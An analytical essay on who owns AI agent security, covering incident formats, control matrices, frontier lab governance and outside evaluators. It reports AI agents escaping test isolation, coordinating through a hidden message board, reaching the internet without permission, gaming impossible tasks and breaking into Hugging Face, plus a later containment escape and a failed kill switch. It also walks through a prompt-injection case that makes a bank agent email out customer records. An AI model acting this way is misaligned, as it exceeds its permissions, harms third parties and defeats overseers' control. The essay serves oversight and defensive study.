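*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and having the surrounding system enforce the rules. Unlike a manager who gradually gives a good employee more freedom, an engineer doesn't relax the limits on an untrusted component because it has behaved well. The engineer's approach is safer for an agent that reads strangers' email.

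### One attack in five formats

The bank's staff could document the theft of customer records in at least five common formats. MITRE ATLAS, run by the research nonprofit MITRE, is a public catalog of techniques that attackers use against AI. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of ten major risks in language model applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An evaluation measures the share of repeated attempts that succeed.

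Zeltser and Yu's *AI Defense Matrix* cross-references ATLAS and the OWASP list, which helps readers find the right entries for the first two rows.

| Format | Stolen records | What gets lost | Invented refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, then use of the agent's tools, then data leakage | Who decided to give the agent email | No natural entry, since nobody attacked |
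| OWASP list | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency | The order of events and the size of the loss | Misinformation |
| NIST taxonomy | Attack on privacy by someone who controls text the model reads | Whether the bank's defenses worked | No natural entry |
| CVSS | 7.5 or 5.9, depending on one judgment | How often the attack succeeds | 0 |
| Evaluation | A success rate, such as 3 in 500 | The harm from each success | A failure rate, if someone writes the test |

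ATLAS suits security analysts because they already use a similar MITRE catalog for ordinary intrusions. It also helps them talk to ML engineers, because people can match its techniques to stages of the engineers' work. *Towards Secure MLOps* matches them to the whole process, from collecting data to monitoring a live model, with examples from real incidents and red-team exercises.

Of the five, only the OWASP list has an entry for each of the bank's failures. Its entry "excessive agency" means that an agent has more access or freedom than its job requires. The product team made that choice, which a description of the attacker's steps can easily leave out.

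Under NIST's taxonomy, staff would have to classify the attack as direct or indirect. A direct attack comes from the model's main user, and an indirect one comes from a third party who plants text for the model to find. The bank's attacker wrote to customer support like any user, but hid the instructions in a message as a third party would. Two careful analysts could classify the attack differently, so the bank's yearly totals for each type could depend on which analyst classified it.

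CVSS appears more exact. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, suppose the attacker works over the internet, needs no account and no help from a victim, and exposes highly confidential data without altering anything. If the analyst also treats the agent and the records as one system, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6

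exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which counts as high severity. The factor 0.77 means the attack has low complexity, so an attacker can expect it to work repeatedly. If the hidden text works only once in 20 attempts, the analyst might instead choose high complexity, which has a factor of 0.44 and lowers the score to 5.9, or medium. Yet an attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost, and the chance that at least one works is over 99%.

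Researchers have tried to adapt such scores to AI systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) estimates the risk of prompt injection in a medical system by using published vulnerabilities in other products as stand-ins. This supplies the inputs the formula needs, but the resulting score partly reflects those other products. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) includes ratings of eight prompt injections, which language models assessed using a different method, the OWASP Risk Rating. The scores ranged from 1.9 (medium) to 4.4 (critical), so listing "prompt injection" on a risk register gives little indication of how serious the problem is.

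An evaluation measures what CVSS leaves out, but its result applies only to the system tested. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents that manage customer relations. With one model running in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, 66.4% of indirect attacks and 83.3% of direct ones succeeded. With the same model in another framework, OpenClaw, the rates were 50.9% and 67.8%. An ML team's figure may therefore no longer hold after the product team changes the software around the model.

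A lower failure rate may also fall short of what a security team needs. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of test runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. An ML team would be pleased with that, but a bank's security team would want to know whether it could rule out a leak, which no success rate can establish.

The formats work best together. A single incident record could hold the ATLAS sequence, the OWASP categories and the measured success rate, much as Grinnell's forms served both collectors and biologists. The bank would have to add a field for the person who must act, because none of the five formats has one.

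### Tools that more than one team can use

A model scanner checks a model's files for code that would run when someone opens them. It could have caught malicious code if an attacker had planted any through Microsoft's exposed storage link, but it can't detect a model's tendency to invent refund policies.

Checks that run whenever a developer submits a change, as in DevSecOps, can evaluate the agent's behavior and confirm that hard limits are still in place. In one of the test sets that Hong and colleagues studied, an airline's agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because only the prompt prohibited it. Ordinary software can enforce that rule by checking the date and blocking the request.

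Across three test sets, Hong and colleagues judged that software could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. When they added such checks, agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries something else. A rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval" also makes an unusually good boundary object because the product manager, the lawyer and the security analyst can all read it and will mostly agree on what it means. But a check on the refund tool wouldn't stop the agent from promising a refund.

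Logs let several teams examine one event for different purposes. Security analysts want to see which account the agent used, what tools it called and where the data went. The ML team needs the prompt, the model's version and the full conversation. Teams also dispute whether to keep all of this, because the conversations contain customers' private information. In the Trellix survey, 46% of CISOs named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, making it the most common barrier.

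A bill of materials for a model lists its parts, such as the base model, training datasets and software libraries, with their versions. If a supplier announces a fault in one version of a part, a company can look up which of its products use that version. For a rented model, the list may contain little more than a name and a version number unless the supplier provides the rest.

An incident playbook sets out in advance who does what after a failure. Zeltser and Yu list several responses that would suit the theft of the records, including ending the session, canceling the agent's credentials and restoring an earlier prompt. Security staff can usually cancel credentials themselves, but the prompt often belongs to the product team. A useful playbook would therefore specify whether an analyst on duty overnight may change the prompt without consulting anyone first.

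### Matrices that assign controls to owners

The AI Defense Matrix has eight rows for kinds of AI asset, such as models, training data and agents' credentials. Its six columns come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each of the 48 cells lists suggested controls, and a company using the matrix fills in the owners. Zeltser and Yu put two assets in the same row if the same team defends both with the same tools, so the rows already reflect an assumption about how companies divide the work.

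The bank could assign all 48 cells and still have nobody testing the model's answers to refund questions. Zeltser and Yu place OWASP's misinformation risk in the row for models, where they suggest detecting problems by watching for drift and checking the model's integrity. A model that has invented refund policies since its first day would pass both checks. This limit is reasonable for a tool meant to defend AI systems, but a governance office could easily mistake the tool for a full list of AI duties.

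Other matrices divide work between companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix groups controls into 18 domains and indicates which kinds of company should carry them out, including cloud providers, model providers and the businesses that build applications. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has worked on a similar division, which it calls "shared responsibility". The term comes from cloud computing, where the provider protects the data centers and the customer protects its own settings and data.

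These divisions would help the bank negotiate with its supplier over who tests an update. They would help less in dividing work among the bank's own teams, because the matrix puts them all in a single column. A bank would probably need one matrix for its contracts and another for its staff.

NIST has also been writing a voluntary profile that adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, IR 8596, in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The preliminary draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. Zeltser and Yu have matched its concepts to the rows of their table. Companies that build ownership tables on the preliminary text will probably need to revise them.

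### Whether companies use them

Appel's (2025) literature review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that practitioners rarely use the standard formats for describing models and datasets, and that these formats mostly omit security. In one study it covered, fewer than half of the models had a model card (a short standard description that accompanies a model), and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

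People may not read even a complete document carefully. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) notes that many practitioners skim documents and then ask their questions in meetings. It also finds little direct evidence that documentation improves governance. *AI LEGO* (2025) describes AI teams coordinating through a patchwork of tickets, shared files and meetings. A bank might do better to add a field to a ticket people already use than to introduce a new form.

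Security teams also prefer the tools they already have. In the survey by Zeltser and Yu, products made specifically for AI security were the least common way to secure AI, behind general-purpose tools, features from AI and cloud providers, and controls that companies built themselves. The survey shows which measures companies use, but not whether those measures prevent failures. None of the sources here compares companies' failures before and after they adopted a shared standard.

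A more serious objection is that teams can fill in a matrix instead of making a decision. Ren and colleagues draw on organizational research to warn that when results are hard to measure, red teaming can become a formality that uses up resources on compliance. The same could happen to a matrix. Star, in a passage that Moore quotes, later wrote that administrators and regulators often try to standardize boundary objects over time. A document that helped two teams negotiate may then become a form they fill in for a third team.

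Suppose the bank marks prompt-injection defense as covered in its matrix and names the security team as owner. The security team installs a filter. Nobody has decided whether an agent that reads strangers' messages should also be able to email customer records, but the matrix makes it look as if that decision has been made.

Zeltser advises companies to choose the cells of the matrix that matter most to them and give each one an owner, so that "everyone's responsibility" doesn't become no one's. Filling in a matrix can also be more useful than the finished product if two teams discover that each expected the other to do a job.

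A bank can check whether its matrix contains real decisions by asking each named owner what would happen if their control failed the day before launch. The assignment is real if the owner can delay the launch or knows who will decide and by when, but not if the owner would only email the product team.

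## Who decides inside frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published documents that partly explain who on their staff can delay a launch. These documents concern much worse failures than an invented refund policy or OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

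### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test it for these abilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning it would make an existing danger significantly worse, or the "Critical" threshold, meaning it would create a new kind of danger.

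If a model crosses a threshold, staff write another report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. The SAG can then recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

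The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who objects too often could lose the seat. A reasonable argument for this design is that it makes the chief executive answerable for every release. If the SAG had a veto, the chief executive could blame it for any bad release it had let through. The board is the main check on the chief executive, and it is a better check on releases than on training, because it can order OpenAI to withdraw a product but can't undo a break-in by a model that staff were still testing.

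The heads of security and law have smaller roles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lets the CISO and the general counsel propose changes to it, along with the SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and other executives. The legal department runs the process and decides which changes are necessary. The head of OpenAI's safety organization also works with the SAG to oversee the *Preparedness Framework*. Neither document gives the safety head, the CISO or the general counsel a vote of their own on a release, though a general counsel can probably still stop one by warning that it would be illegal.

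The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The legal framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an accident that killed 100 people would count under it but fall far short of "severe harm" under the *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published the legal framework on May 28, 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

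### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025

*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the 2025 versions of three companies' rules. Under Anthropic's rules, high-risk cases went to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. This gave outsiders a larger role than OpenAI's rules did. Anthropic also planned to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals.

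At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an alert threshold would trigger a response plan. The plan would go for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell from this wording which council could reject the plan. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, because the chief executive decides.

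An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies stated only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

OpenAI had to use its power to pause in the summer of 2026. Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is about Anthropic's models and doesn't address how well the company's decision process would work if the guardrails failed.

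### One incident with two owners

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another escaped and cooperated. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to pass the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

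OpenAI first presented its model's hack of a startup as a security matter. In a statement filed under "Security" on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling it a "significant security incident", though the headline makes it sound more like disobedience. Both descriptions are right, because the model broke into a company's servers and its developers didn't want it to behave that way.

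OpenAI divided the investigation the same way. The security company CrowdStrike helped establish what the agents did inside the two companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, examined why the models behaved as they did.

The same division probably delayed the response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. A service failed on July 4, and the security team opened an incident the next day. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. By July 8 the agents were communicating again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's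 security monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19.

Closing the hole and rebuilding the system is a sensible response to an ordinary intrusion. It works less well when the intruder is the company's own model and the company then restarts that model on the same task. Someone who knew about the May observations might have asked why the agents were trying to get out at all.

OpenAI identifies several causes in its account but doesn't assign them to teams, so the right-hand column below is a guess based on the usual division of work.

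| What contributed | Who was best placed to change it |
|---|---|
| The test environment did not contain the agents | Security and infrastructure engineers |
| Training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating | Researchers who train the models |
| Agents kept trying tasks that may have been impossible | Designers of the evaluation |
| The software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests | Safety researchers and the staff running the tests |
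| The warning from May did not reach the people responding in July | Managers of incident response |

The third and least obvious cause involves tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the break-in. Teaching agents to stop when a task looks impossible might have removed much of their motive, but a security team searching for network flaws would be unlikely to think of it.

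OpenAI ran this evaluation without the safeguards it had built for customers, the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT. It later found that adding them could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the estimate.

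Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the behavior of agents doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". The company is adding rules for misaligned behavior to the AI safety plan. The rules will specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a job, isolate a system or approve a restart.

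### Pausing training

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's responses) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some training and testing under its strictest security rules and postponed much of the rest until safer environments were available.

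Whether this followed the framework depends on how one interprets "might" and whether OpenAI had decided what counted as adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the document. A rule is a weak constraint if a company rewrites it just as it starts to bind, although the 2025 version had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

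The new alert rules give doubt more weight than it had with GPT-4o, when good test results outweighed testers' unease. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. They are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Paging three teams creates the volunteer's dilemma again, since each may expect another to press the button. To address this, OpenAI plans to have software end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. The monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. Researchers whose own budgets have to cover it will have a reason to argue for exemptions.

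The authority to stop a job doesn't help if the stop fails. On September 20, another research model escaped a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, and Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) describes an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

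A rehearsal might have exposed the fault. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had deprioritized "safety drills" in favor of continuous red teaming. It didn't describe the drills, so they may never have included stopping a training job.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks every job in which a research model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. That is the right default, because a failure then interrupts research instead of leaving the models running unsupervised.

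The 35-second halt begins only after someone decides to stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply, a stop could take an hour and 35 seconds, with the halt itself taking about 1% of that time. Most of the possible improvement would therefore come from deciding faster. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases by itself, which would also settle which team has to act.

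### Safety cases

OpenAI now reviews a model before its own staff begin using it and again before release. It has also started to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, built to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries where accidents can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, have used safety cases for much longer.

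*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

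A safety case could help divide work, because each part of the argument needs evidence from different people. Suppose the claim is that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. Alignment researchers might argue that the model rarely tries to escape, security engineers that an attempt would fail, and the monitoring team that staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time.

Suppose the model tries to escape in one run out of 10, containment fails in one attempt out of 50, and monitoring misses one escape in 10. If these chances are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run out of 5,000. If nobody has turned on the monitoring, it happens in one run out of 500, even though the other two teams' evidence is as good as before. The chances may not be independent, because a model that is good at escaping may also be good at avoiding notice.

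Someone has to be responsible for the whole safety case as well as for its parts. At OpenAI, the natural candidate is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which already weighs a model's abilities against its safeguards. But when a company writes and approves its own safety case, the document can still overstate how safe the model is, and if it looks impressive, a junior engineer might find it harder to object.

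### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, promised a dedicated team to test the limits of models, run evaluations and combine the results in reports (quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in.

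An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial above the original text of its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

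The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams at OpenAI had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and TNW points out that OpenAI doesn't dispute this. The accounts differ largely over whether several specialists under one executive still count as a team, which is a smaller disagreement than the headlines suggest. It matters more whether anyone still has the job of combining the specialists' findings.

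The July incident shows why that job matters. The cybersecurity lead would study how well the model could attack, and an alignment researcher would study whether it followed instructions, but the danger came from both together. A central team is also easier to hold to account, because regulators, reporters and the company's own staff know whose judgment to question. And if the team has no product to ship, it has less reason to play down a problem.

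TNW also gives the case against a central team, which can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on" while the people who know the models best write none of the assessments. Placing specialists with the builders avoids these problems, and security departments have often done the same and considered it an improvement.

Microsoft's SDL supports a mixed approach, since product teams did most of the work but a small central team ran the final review. OpenAI's arrangement could be similar if Jain's office combines the specialists' findings and can delay a model. If it mainly collects their reports, the critics have a good point.

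OpenAI slowed its training in August, after the reorganization, so the new structure didn't prevent it from holding back. But this is weak evidence about routine cases, because a lab with almost any structure would react to a break-in that made headlines around the world. TNW notes that OpenAI hasn't revealed who decided to slow the training.

Frequent reorganization is itself a problem. TNW counts preparedness as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after the superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the end of another team, whose seven members moved elsewhere. That team's job, however, was to promote the company's mission rather than to test models.

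Written rules go out of date when people change jobs. In May, the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who could propose changes. By mid-August, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. An engineer who wanted to raise a warning that month could have followed the framework and still not known whom to contact.

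### What carries over from ordinary companies

The need for named owners applies to frontier labs in almost the same way. The team that saw the agents' messages in May resembles the data scientists who told interviewers that security was someone else's job, except that it had noticed something important. Because senior staff leave so often, a lab probably also needs to name a deputy for each owner.

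Authority to stop also carries over to labs, and in one respect it is easier to use. Halting a research job delays the lab's own work but doesn't take a service away from customers, as switching off the imaginary bank's support agent would. The delay can still matter a lot when rivals keep going. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

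Shared logs are at least as useful in a lab. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted ML engineers to send their logs to the security team's monitoring software, and the information missing in July 2026 was the kind those logs contain. People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so other models have to read most of it. Privacy is less of an obstacle than at a bank, because agents in a research test aren't usually handling customers' conversations.

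The advice about access limits applies less well to frontier labs because it depends on the model being unable to defeat the software that enforces them. OpenAI's agents defeated such software in a test designed to elicit that skill. A frontier lab still needs strict limits, but it can't assume they will never fail.

A lab also builds the model, so it can change how the model behaves as well as limit what it can do. OpenAI is changing its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The bank could only ask its supplier for such a change. Researchers who train models therefore do more of the repair than a bank's ML team does, and they bear more of the responsibility for the model's behavior.

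The timing also differs, because the bank's product manager can prevent most harm by delaying the launch, while the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had not been launched. OpenAI's 2025 framework attached most of its checks to deployment and covered models still in development mainly when the company forecast a severe risk. A check just before release would have come too late, so the staff who start and restart training runs need the kind of scrutiny that a bank gives its product managers.

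A lab builds its own model, so it has no supplier to blame for it. It can blame suppliers of other software, and OpenAI reported flaws in another company's product after the July incident, but fixing those flaws doesn't change what the agents were trying to do. The bank also gets some protection from having a supplier, because the two companies have different interests and therefore a reason to check each other's claims. A lab lacks that protection because it is both the model's builder and its first user.

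### How much outsiders can verify

OpenAI's framework requires the company to record the advice of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and employees can request a summary. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major releases, but may shorten or redact them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the chief executive has rejected the SAG's advice, whether the chief information security officer has ever objected to a training run, or how much the board learned before a decision.

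OpenAI has been unusually open about the July incident, including the warnings it missed. But its account mostly uses "we", as its account of the GPT-4o update did, and doesn't identify the team that saw the first signs or explain why the news didn't spread further. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, or it may have had nobody to tell, and those failures need different remedies.

A lab could publish a yearly count of how often its leaders overruled their safety advisers, and doing so would not reveal any technical secrets. But a count of zero could mean either that leaders always accept the advice or that advisers have learned not to recommend anything the leaders would refuse.

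## Confidentiality rules and outside evaluators

To check what a lab's leaders knew before a decision, someone outside the responsible team has to read test results, logs and incident records. The lab's security team has good reasons to let as few people as possible read them.

Ordinary companies have a milder version of this conflict. After the imaginary bank's agent emails out a customer's records, the incident file contains the customer's data and the exact wording of the attack that caused the leak. The security team therefore limits the file to the people handling the incident. The product manager, who must decide whether the agent keeps its email access, gets a one-page summary. If the summary omits that the attack worked on the second try, the product manager may well make the wrong decision.

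### What the labs are protecting

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, argues for restricting access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model without paying to train it. The report describes 38 ways to steal them. It recommends keeping few copies, storing them on closely monitored systems, and reducing the number of people with access. It sets out five levels of security and concludes that labs could not yet reach the highest, which is meant to stop the most capable governments.

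Such limits slow research because a scientist may have to wait for permission to try an idea. Since 2024, they have also served to guard against the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that could block harm from the company's own models.

The case for secrecy is strongest for weights, and evaluators seldom need a copy because they can query the model on the lab's own computers. Logs and training records are harder to protect because evaluators have to read them and will remember their contents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The second reason is legitimate, but a company could more easily stretch it to hide something embarrassing.

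Outside evaluators can also leak confidential information. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not access anything sensitive.

METR has strict confidentiality rules. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model may see its outputs (METR, 2026). METR also tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. These rules make it easier for a lab to trust METR, but they also mean the public can't take METR's silence about a lab as a sign that all is well.

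### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on models nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions before launch since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise inside the company long before then. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which evaluators can't learn about by questioning the model. Apollo Research is in the business of testing models, so it gains from wider access, but the July incident supports its argument.

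In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth case, so part of the benefit of sharing records with an outside evaluator came from having to gather them.

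Giving outsiders access can also improve security. In separate three-week exercises, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. RAND's report also recommends hiring outsiders to attack a lab's defenses, so following its security advice means giving some outsiders access.

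### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The first reports appeared on October 1, 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

By October 9, the three fired safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had given their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI answered that day in a statement on X. It repeated that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

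ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also includes the researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but gave no further details. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

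The two sides disagree more clearly about motive than about facts. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still broken a rule about what to send or who had to approve it. Balesni's editing shows care, but it also means Balesni decided what counted as sensitive, and OpenAI's rules may have assigned that decision to someone else.

But if the rules are so strict that people can't do their jobs without bending them, a company can find a violation whenever it wants one. It would help to know whether colleagues who shared information the same way kept their jobs.

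In its statements, OpenAI doesn't identify the information, the recipients, the rule or any resulting harm. It also gives the same explanation for all three people, although Korbak and Balesni describe different work and the news reports contain no specific allegation against Wang. METR could probably say whether it received anything it shouldn't have, but that would mean using non-public information to comment on a lab. The board's Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the sensitive material.

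The dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI was right. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their firing had already discouraged open disagreement. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's firing will find it safest to tell METR very little. A lab could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may share with an evaluator and naming someone who must rule on unclear requests within a day.

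### What the access agreements allow

In September 2026, before the dismissals, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The agreements came in the two months after the dismissals.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six people from METR access to its internal AI tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

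OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with different assignments: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. More detail appears in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

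| Evaluator and lab | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | What the lab may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Its risk assessments, and whether redactions affected its findings | Confidential information, through "narrow" redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some of the researchers | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
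| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | Results on released models only, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
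| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information |

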